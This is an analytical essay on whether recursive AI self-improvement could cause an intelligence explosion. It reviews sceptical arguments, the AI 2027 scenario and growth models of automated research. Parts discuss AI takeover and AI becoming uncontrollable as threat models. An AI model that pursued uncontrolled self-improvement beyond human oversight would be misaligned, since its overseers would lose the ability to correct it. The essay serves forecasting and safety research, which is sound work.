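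People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much they gain.

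An important question for the enhancement view is whether a person with an AI does better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. People tended to make the result worse on tasks where the AI was better, and to improve it on tasks where they were better, though there are fewer tasks of the second kind as AI improves.

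Using AI can also weaken people's unaided skills. Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems, but when they later sat an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it. Another group, whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, did better still in practice and showed no significant loss in the exam. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers working with Anthropic, found a similar effect among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help averaged 50 per cent on a later test of understanding, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked by hand.

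Experts who use AI may lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22 per cent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the clinics could explain part of the fall.

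AI can help people get more done, and a well-designed AI tutor can help them learn without weakening their skills. But these gains depend on having the AI and come largely from its own ability. That makes AI a poor way to make people smarter *before* anyone builds smarter machines, because the best tools arrive only with those machines. It also does little to help someone decide whether an AI's proposal is safe if relying on AI has weakened the skills needed to check it.

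### Whether anyone could be ready in time

A child conceived with embryo selection in 2027 would turn 25 in the early 2050s, about the age when many scientists begin independent research. Stronger methods have yet to be invented. A reasonable guess is that stem-cell methods will take ten to twenty years to develop.

| Method | Years to develop | Years to grow up and train | First researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
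| Embryo selection as sold now | 0 | about 25 | early 2050s |
| Repeated selection with stem cells | 10 to 20, if it works | about 25 | 2060s or early 2070s |
| Adult editing or implants | probably decades | a few | unknown |

A gifted child might start at 18, which would save seven years. AI might also speed up the biotechnology, but it can't shorten childhood much. If Hassabis is right that artificial general intelligence will arrive in about 2030, the children conceived in 2027 will be two or three years old. If it doesn't arrive until the 2060s, they will be in mid-career, and the first children from the stronger methods may be starting their careers.

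*Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (August 2026) is Benson-Tilsen's answer to the objection in its title. "Reprogenetics" is his word for choosing or changing the genes of future children. He concedes at the start that the technology is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. He uses "AGI" to mean an AI that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon afterwards, which is a stricter definition than many forecasters use.

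But he thinks nobody should be very confident that it will come so soon. He thinks present AI models get most of their abilities by copying what people have already worked out, and that they are still much worse than people at learning from few examples and forming new ideas. He also expects AI to speed up the most important research only a little, because writing code is not what holds that research back.

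Three months later, Alpöge and Claude produced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which volunteers then verified in Lean. This counts against the idea that AI is good only where it has many human examples to follow. It counts less against the rest of his argument, since proofs are far easier to check than new ideas about how minds work.

His other main reply is that enhancement is worth having even if it will probably come too late. He estimates that having enhanced people ten years sooner would reduce the risk by a percentage point. He calculates that this holds even if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already come, an assumption he calls extremely aggressive. The calculated reduction is an upper limit, because it counts the world as saved once the enhanced people are ready. They are unlikely to be ready in time. If the chance of AGI is 5 per cent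 a year, there is a 28 per cent chance that it will not have arrived after 25 years, and a 17 per cent chance after 35. At 10 per cent a year, the chances are 7 and 2.5 per cent.

A pause would change those odds, but Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement would be needed just as much during one. If nobody uses the time to prepare a lasting solution, he says, the danger will be the same when the pause ends. If enhanced people are the solution, having them a year earlier is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. He adds that very few people work on the problem, so one more would make an unusually large difference.

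He also rejects the suggestion to work on adults instead. Billions of people already carry different combinations of genes, so researchers can learn which ones go with high intelligence by studying them. No such data exist for adult treatments. Each experiment might take a year and produce a single result, and researchers can't use animals instead because nobody has a good measure of animal intelligence. He would gladly join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but expects anything smaller to take decades.

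This is a good case for spending some money on enhancement as insurance, but it gives little reason to expect enhanced people to arrive first, and Benson-Tilsen does not claim that they will.

### Whether the gains would continue

Vinge included biological improvement among the possible ways to start a singularity. In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Hanson (1998) doubted that improvement of any kind of mind would keep accelerating, so even if a first generation of enhanced people set about enhancing the next, the gains might not speed up. People usually make the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder as they get better at it. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and after enough years another year of school adds less. The rise in IQ scores that Walsh also cited kept a steady pace, even though each generation was better at such tests than the one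 that taught it. Computers made chip designers far more capable, but chips kept improving at the same rate because the designs got harder too.

Hanson also distinguished a one-time jump in output from faster growth. If everyone became 10 per cent better at their work, output would rise once, by about 10 per cent, but it would not necessarily grow any faster the year after.

Some of the genetic evidence fits his pattern. Going from one embryo to ten adds more than going from ten to a hundred, and selection can add nothing further once an embryo has all the known helpful variants. But that limit may be very far off, since thousands of variants affect intelligence and each person has only some of the helpful ones. Benson-Tilsen calculates a large gain in a single generation without assuming any acceleration, and enhanced scientists might find methods that nobody has thought of.

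Even then, human enhancement would be a slow way to reach an intelligence explosion. Each round takes about 25 years, because the new researchers have to grow up before they can improve on the methods that produced them. An AI company can train a new model in months, so if each round brought equal returns in both cases, AI would go through dozens of rounds before the first enhanced children finished school.

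## The view that no explosion is near, and the case against it

Fast rounds of improvement produce an explosion only if the gains do not shrink too quickly from one round to the next. Many sceptics think they would shrink too quickly, and others doubt that AI companies can start the process at all. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or even whether one is possible, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a story that futurists have been telling since the 1960s. The age of the idea does not make it wrong, but other sceptics have given more detailed reasons for doubt.

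### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an answer to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, scientists would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these by 2045.

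Allen and Greaves's main reason was the "complexity brake". The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs also come at irregular intervals, so faster computers would not speed up brain science to match. Allen and Greaves believed that nobody could write the software without a deep understanding of cognition.

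Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than the finished brain, because it has to fit in the genome. By his estimate, the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and only half of that concerns the brain. That half is less than many software systems contain. He also recalled that halfway through the 15-year Human Genome Project, scientists had sequenced only 1 per cent of the genome. Critics thought the project was failing, but the share sequenced needed only seven more doublings to pass 100 per cent.

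A short recipe can still be very hard to decipher, so the size of the genome does not show how long brain science will take. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) made the better reply that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He was thinking of brain scans, but the makers of language models have since proved his point in another way, by building capable software without the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. The complexity brake could still slow AI research, which is also a science with a growing number of specialised findings. The deadline of 2045 is still nearly two decades away.

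### Exponential curves that turn out to be S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argues that every exponential curve in real life is the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens out towards a ceiling. On the standard S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has gone:

growth rate = starting rate × (1 − share of the ceiling already reached)

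A quantity at 1 per cent of its ceiling still grows at 99 per cent of its starting rate, so its growth looks exponential. The rate falls to 87 per cent of its starting value when the quantity reaches 13 per cent of the ceiling, and to 50 per cent at the halfway point. Modis thinks growth can start to look explosive no later than about the 13 per cent point. From there the quantity can grow by a factor of at most about 7.7 (1 ÷ 0.13). He puts the remaining growth at roughly a factor of ten in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*.

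People have mistaken S-curves for growth without limit before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to technology and then to thought itself, and predicted in 1909 that progress would be heading straight for infinity by 2025. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion.

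Modis has tested his own view by counting milestones in the history of life and technology. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he says that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none arrived. This result depends heavily on what counts as a milestone, since someone else might have counted the rise of neural networks. His S-curve still predicts a milestone around 2033, which he suggests could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

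Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve. But according to Fisher and Severini, he argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so the whole "cascade of S-curves" keeps rising exponentially. Language models have had at least one such shift, when companies added training on problems with checkable answers to training on text. But past shifts do not guarantee that another technology will be ready when the current one levels off.

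A more basic problem for Modis is that the early part of a curve does not show how high its ceiling is. A quantity at 1 per cent of its ceiling grows at 99 per cent of its starting rate, and one at 0.01 per cent grows at 99.99 per cent. No realistic measurement of AI progress could distinguish these rates, yet the first quantity has a hundredfold growth left and the second ten-thousandfold. Modis is probably right that growth will level off, but if it does so at a thousand times human ability, there will still have been an intelligence explosion.

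### Whether intelligence can be separated from its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* in 2017. He argued that a mind works only in the setting it is fitted to. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never properly learn to speak. He thought that improving the brain alone could not make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt could not raise a factory's output.

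Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage that December on the website of his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet had relied in part on a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky pointed out that most of those problems have no pattern in them. Even if a coin has come up heads a thousand times, the theorem's average treats tails as equally likely on the next throw. In the real world patterns tend to continue, so some minds are better than others across a wide range of problems. For example, people can work on the Moon and octopuses can't, even though people did not evolve for it.

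Chollet also argued that if intelligence were decisive, the people with the highest IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied, as he had before, that people differ very little compared with the range of possible minds. He said that studying the cleverest chimpanzees would not have shown that a related species could build rockets.

His favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of Go. After three days of playing against itself, it was far better than any human player, although people had been studying the game for centuries. This shows that a machine does not always need a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so the program could learn entirely from simulated games. Chollet's argument is much stronger for subjects such as disease and economics, which a computer cannot simulate perfectly.

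The most important part of the essay is about feedback loops. Like Chiang, Chollet thought that improvement happens in civilisation as a whole, but he added that its progress has been only linear because bottlenecks always appear. Physics, for example, advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the half-century before, in his view. Yudkowsky objected that the world economy is also a feedback loop and has grown exponentially. He also guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had ordinary access to computers, the field would move perhaps fifty times faster.

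Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science has progressed at a steady pace. He blamed this mostly on human bureaucracy but gave little evidence. If the reason is instead that discoveries get harder, machines will face the same difficulty.

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, rejects the idea that minds can be ranked. His essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, describes intelligence as a mixture of many abilities. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it cleverer than a person. Kelly expects machines to beat people in many separate ways, but he doesn't expect any single machine to beat them at everything. His reasons are that engineers can't optimise every part of a design at once, and that a general-purpose tool does each job worse than a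 specialised one.

An intelligence explosion does not require a single scale, though. Chalmers had already pointed out that the argument works for any ability that helps a machine create others with more of that ability. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a still greater one. Later evidence has also weakened his point about specialised tools. Claude, a general-purpose model, proved a theorem that no specialist had been able to prove.

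Kelly also asks why human intelligence should not be close to the maximum. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, reply that computers have usually gone straight past the human level once they could do a task at all. In about a year, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the best. There is evidently no general barrier at the human level, although the success of separate programs at separate tasks does not show that one machine could surpass humans at all of them.

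Kelly's most lasting objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He says reading and reasoning cannot reveal how cells age without a great many experiments, some of them slow. This is hard to dispute in biology. Experiments in AI research run on computers and can be much faster, but they use up compute, which even a brilliant researcher cannot produce by thinking.

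### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes only the rapid growth that an explosion would require. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most versions of the hypothesis require faster growth than that. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that growth will be anything like this fast.

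He first argues that growth at such speeds, sustained over such a range, would be extraordinary, so people who predict it need extraordinary evidence. This is fair, but it only sets the standard that the evidence has to meet. People also disagree about what counts as extraordinary. In a comment on Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one reader argued that economic growth has accelerated over most of history. The reply was that the world has moved from slower to faster kinds of growth, none of which was itself accelerating.

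Good ideas also get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Keeping computer chips improving at the same pace took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, which leaves even a cleverer angler with the harder ones.

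Thorstad is right that the difficulty lies in the problem, so handing it to a machine won't remove it. But AI could also supply far more researchers. The reader who argued that economic growth has accelerated also pointed to standard economic models in which growth accelerates even as ideas get harder to find, provided AI can replace most human work and the proceeds pay for more AI. A defender of the paper answered that these models describe the economy, while Thorstad was writing about the intelligence of machines. That distinction matters less for AI research, where the models would predict more AI researchers.

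The third reason is bottlenecks. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a process and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Even speeding up the nine-tenths a thousandfold makes the whole only 9.9 times faster. One of Harris's readers replied that the ingredients of AI progress can partly replace each other, for instance when researchers short of data find algorithms that need less of it. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into a year, which is slower than in Bostrom's model but still faster than most institutions could handle.

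The fourth reason is that physical limits are making chips harder to improve. Transistors are already about ten atoms wide, chips overheat if they take in too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits are real, but they apply to hardware more than to algorithms. AI companies have also made up for slower improvement in chips by buying many more of them, though money and electricity will eventually limit how many they can buy and run. The argument doesn't show that these limits will take effect before machines are far more capable than people.

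Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Kurzweil said something similar to Kelly, that each new level of AI takes exponentially more computation.

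But whether a gain is linear depends on the unit. Every 400 points added to a chess rating multiplies the player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure on which AI performance has improved exponentially. METR's estimate of task length is now a good candidate. It is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that AI completes half the time. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three or four months since 2024. But task length is not the same as intelligence, and companies have been spending exponentially more to increase it.

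Thorstad's criticism of his opponents is more convincing than some of his own five reasons. Chalmers had defended proportional gains by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer. Bostrom's model was based on chips having improved under roughly constant effort, but the effort grew enormously. So neither showed that an explosion was likely. But a weak argument for an explosion is not evidence against one, and since Thorstad wrote the paper, people have seen AI do some of the research.

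### Sceptics who accept the recent progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world, but slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they use "normal technology" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed society but were not a separate species with plans of their own. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from people's adoption of those products, which happens at the speed of human institutions. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors, for example, saw large gains only decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around the new motors.

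The economics writer Noah Smith described a similar delay with AI on his blog, Noahpinion, earlier in 2026. He wrote that the intelligence explosion had already begun, yet most people were still commuting, sitting at computers and collecting the same kind of pay cheque. But slow adoption by the rest of the economy would not necessarily slow an AI company, which can give a new model to its own researchers the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that an explosion in a laboratory would take time to change ordinary life, but a weaker case that it will not happen.

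The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that are often made together: that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce machines far more capable than any person, and that those machines will transform the world soon afterwards. He is sceptical of the combination, partly because very dramatic predictions usually fail. But he says responsible sceptics should admit what AI can already do and should not assume that human thought contains something a machine could never have.

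Williams concedes, as many sceptics would not, that he knows of no knockdown argument against the three predictions, so people making decisions for society have to allow that they may be true. He also concedes, again unlike many sceptics, that the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale. They are reasons to expect slower self-improvement, patchier superhuman abilities and more gradual effects, but not a different eventual outcome. The same is true of nearly all the arguments above. Ideas getting harder to find, bottlenecks and slow adoption are all reasons to expect delay, and only a ceiling near the human level would change where AI ends up.

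Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has come to think that the debate may be the wrong way to discuss AI safety. He says almost every conversation on the subject in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. His doubt has some merit, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether it came from a sudden jump or from ten years of steady work. But speed affects how much time people have to respond. If AI would become uncontrollable after ten more doublings in ability, governments would have ten years at one doubling a year, and one year if progress were ten times faster.

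### The case that automated research leads to superhuman AI

The best-known detailed version of the opposing case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company whose AI systems gradually take over its research.

1. An AI becomes better than the best human programmers. The company runs 200,000 copies, which together do the work of 50,000 top programmers at 30 times human speed.
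2. Algorithms start to improve about four times as fast as before. The gain is this small because programming is only part of research, and the copies have to wait for compute to run their experiments.
3. The faster progress leads to an AI that is also better than people at choosing and interpreting experiments. Several hundred thousand copies bring the pace to about fifty times normal, or roughly a year's progress every week.
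4. At that pace the company soon has an AI that surpasses the best humans at every kind of intellectual work.

The scenario therefore already includes the bottlenecks that sceptics emphasise. A large number of tireless programmers achieve only a fourfold gain. The step that most needs evidence is the later fiftyfold gain, which comes from a machine with better research taste.

Anthropic's 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement argues from the company's own experience. Salvaggio cites its statement in May that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. Newport reads the essay as claiming that the models will go on to program far more capable versions of themselves. Writing most of the code is part of that process, but people could still be making the most important decisions.

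The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, tries to fill this gap with a comparison to mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics in the ways that matter, because much of it consists of patiently trying combinations of ideas from neighbouring fields, and researchers can test the results, so developers can give models thousands of rounds of practice. He adds that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed. He expects algorithms to improve radically faster once these systems match the best human researchers.

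Salvaggio describes an experiment that provides contrary evidence. Researchers gave AI agents questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, and asked the scientists who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they were bad at deciding what evidence would settle a question, and they kept going when an approach had obviously failed. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects automated research immediately. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because models were once just as bad at research mathematics.

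Patel's comparison also leaves out the cost of testing ideas for training large models. AI models can practise on small, cheap experiments, but ideas that work on a small model sometimes fail on a large one.

### The questions of fact that divide the two sides

Fisher and Severini argued in January 2025 that this dispute was mainly philosophical, with each side relying on its own picture of how history and technology work. That was true of the arguments about infinite curves, but much of the remaining dispute is about facts that people can investigate.

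- Are the returns to research high enough for a runaway? Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls them the returns on cognitive reinvestment and considers them the key issue. Thorstad expects the returns to fall, as does the writer Ramez Naam, who has argued that diminishing returns will keep an explosion from happening soon.
- How much faster would AI research go if the researchers thought much faster but had no extra compute? *AI 2027* assumes a factor of four for superhuman programmers and fifty for superhuman researchers.
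- Can AI acquire research taste by practising on cheap experiments, or does it need results that only large and expensive ones can provide?
- How far above the best human researchers is the ceiling, and will money, electricity or chips run short before AI gets there?
- How quickly can the rest of the world put new abilities to use, especially where the work involves factories, hospitals or laws?

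## Whether self-improvement would feed itself or run down

Economists can express the returns to research as a single number, which determines whether a self-improving system speeds up or slows down. Let A stand for how good the AI software is, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute. The basic growth equation is:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

The constant k sets the pace, and r determines how much the rate of improvement rises as the software gets better. When A doubles, the rate becomes 2^r times as high. But the next doubling requires twice as much improvement, such as going from 2 to 4 instead of from 1 to 2. Each doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^r, or 2^(1 − r), times as long as the one before.

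If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into about 7.7 years, when the curve reaches a vertical asymptote. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, so the software keeps improving forever, but by a smaller percentage each year.

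| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to improve 1,000-fold | Years to improve a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29 per cent shorter | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 13 per cent shorter | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 15 per cent longer | 20 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 41 per cent longer | 75 | about 2,500 |

These curves are hard to tell apart at first. The first two doublings take 1.9 years with r = 1.2 and 2.1 years with r = 0.8.

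### How AI researchers change the equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model of technological progress in 1995 that helps to explain where r comes from:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers increases their total output by only 62 per cent. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time the technology doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can produce falls to 71 per cent of what it was.

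With a fixed number of human researchers, r equals 1 − β, so progress slows whenever ideas get harder to find. Jones thought real economies had kept growing steadily because the number of researchers kept growing too.

If an AI can do research as well as a person, AI could supply the extra researchers itself. When better software halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord therefore sets the number of researchers to C × A, where C is the compute available to run them. Putting that into Jones's equation raises r to 1 + λ − β, and progress then speeds up whenever λ is larger than β.

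For example, let λ be 0.7 and β be 0.5. When the software doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles and they get 62 per cent more done, but harder ideas reduce growth to 71 per cent of what it would otherwise be. Growth therefore speeds up by about 15 per cent (1.62 × 0.71 ≈ 1.15), which corresponds to r = 1.2. If β is 0.9, harder ideas reduce growth to 54 per cent of what it would otherwise be, so growth slows by about 13 per cent, which corresponds to r = 0.8.

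Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. A company could also use them to make the next generation more intelligent, so he treats the model as something like a lower bound.

Crowding could matter a great deal when a company can run millions of copies of one model. If λ is 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers get about 126 times as much done, but if λ is 0.4, they get only 16 times as much done. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Ramez Naam doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that limits on parallel research could delay a singularity even after AI does all the research. Copies of one model may well keep having the same ideas. But they can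 share results much faster than people do, so experience with human research teams may not be a good guide.

Some papers use the letter r for a different quantity. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses it for the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. In Jones's terms that is λ ÷ β, and "doubling ratio" is a clearer name for it. Both quantities pass 1 where λ equals β, but elsewhere they differ. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the growth exponent is 1.2 and the doubling ratio is 1.4.

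### How much harder ideas get

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues. They compared research effort with progress in computer chips, farming, medicine and individual companies, and in nearly every case each researcher was achieving less than before. Across the United States, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s but the economy was growing no faster, and research productivity was halving about every 13 years.

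Thorstad cites the eighteenfold rise in research effort on chips between 1971 and 2014 as evidence against an explosion, but the figure supports the opposite conclusion if AI does the research. Chip performance doubled about 21 times over that period, or about once every two years, while research effort doubled only about four times. Chip performance therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number might have grown in proportion to chip performance. The workforce would then have grown far more than eighteenfold, and progress would have sped up.

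For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply that each doubling of research effort produces only about a third of a doubling in productivity. A research loop with returns that low would run down. Ideas got harder to find in both chip making and the wider economy, but self-improvement could still feed itself if each improvement brought enough extra research capacity to make up for that. Chip makers also needed ever more expensive factories, which extra researchers could not have replaced.

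### Estimates for AI software

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated doubling ratios for several kinds of software. Its central estimates ranged from about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish to about 3.5 for programs that solve large logic problems, with image recognition at about 1.4. These estimates are rough because nobody kept a good count of how many people were working on each problem. Companies were also using more and more compute for experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added compute.

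In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a simpler estimate for language models. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. The staff of leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips have both roughly tripled each year. If efficiency and research effort both triple, the doubling ratio is 1, which is on the borderline. Other estimates put the yearly gain in efficiency as high as tenfold, which would make the ratio about 2.1 if research effort still tripled.

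Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this uncertainty by trying values of the doubling ratio from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate once AI could do all the work of AI research.

They also expect software to become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after that point before reaching its limits. That would be 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about a factor of ten a year, counting both better software and more compute. They assume that the AI researchers would initially make progress 2 to 32 times as fast. Even with no further acceleration, 6 years of progress at 32 times the pace would take about ten weeks, while 16 years at twice the pace would take eight years.

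Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the estimate of the limits involves a lot of guesswork. A doubling ratio above 1 also may not last. The easiest gains may run out long before the final limit, and progress would then slow.

### What changes when improvement comes in rounds

AI systems improve in rounds, because somebody has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help make its successor. In the growth equation, by contrast, each tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. Ord shows that improving in rounds makes a vertical asymptote much harder to reach.

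If each round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, however short, a vertical asymptote is impossible. Only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite.

That can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers that they keep making faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings are complete within four years. If the rounds instead took 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote.

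The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time
- the improvements add up to more than any finite amount.

Even huge improvements cannot make up for rounds of self-improvement that stay too long. Small or even shrinking improvements are enough if the rounds shorten fast enough and the total improvement still grows without limit.

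Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the most advanced machines for printing chips could take decades. He expects the very short cycles of self-improvement to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes.

But this is little comfort to anyone worried about a runaway. Suppose a system starts at 1 and in each round gains the square of its current level. The growth equation with r = 2 would take it to infinity. In rounds of six months it never reaches infinity, but it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in two and a half years.

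Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. In one course he considers plausible, progress accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles into faster exponential growth once the rounds of self-improvement can't get any shorter, then levels off at some high ceiling.

His analysis also implies a limit on what current data can show. Suppose an AI's abilities grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after that. If this pattern continued, the curve would never reach a vertical asymptote, even though it looks as if it is heading for one. Conversely, returns that are too low for a runaway today could rise later. Measurements over a short period are evidence about what will happen next, but they cannot settle the question without assumptions about the rest of the curve.

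An infinite score may not mean much. If a system's score is the average time it works before making a mistake, the score becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. Ord says METR's estimate of task length is somewhat like such a score. A system with an infinite score could do the kind of computer work in METR's tests with perfect reliability, but might still be worse than people at learning new things.

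### How far the present loop is from sustaining itself

Eth, Davidson and Houlden ask what would happen once AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They call a loop self-sustaining if AI progress keeps accelerating without more human researchers, compute or other outside inputs. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

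A small improvement goes round their loop in three steps.

1. Software becomes 1 per cent more efficient. Judging by past models, this raises the next model's score by about 0.065 points.
2. The better model helps researchers get more done. If a whole point adds 15 per cent to research effort, 0.065 points add about 1 per cent.
3. The extra 1 per cent of research effort makes software about 1 per cent more efficient, since the doubling ratio is about 1.

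The self-improvement loop returns exactly as much as went in if each point raises research productivity by 15 per cent, so that is the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the change would have had to raise research productivity at Anthropic by 15 per cent to reach it.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, AI was not clearly making engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Even with this figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high, the loop falls short of the threshold.

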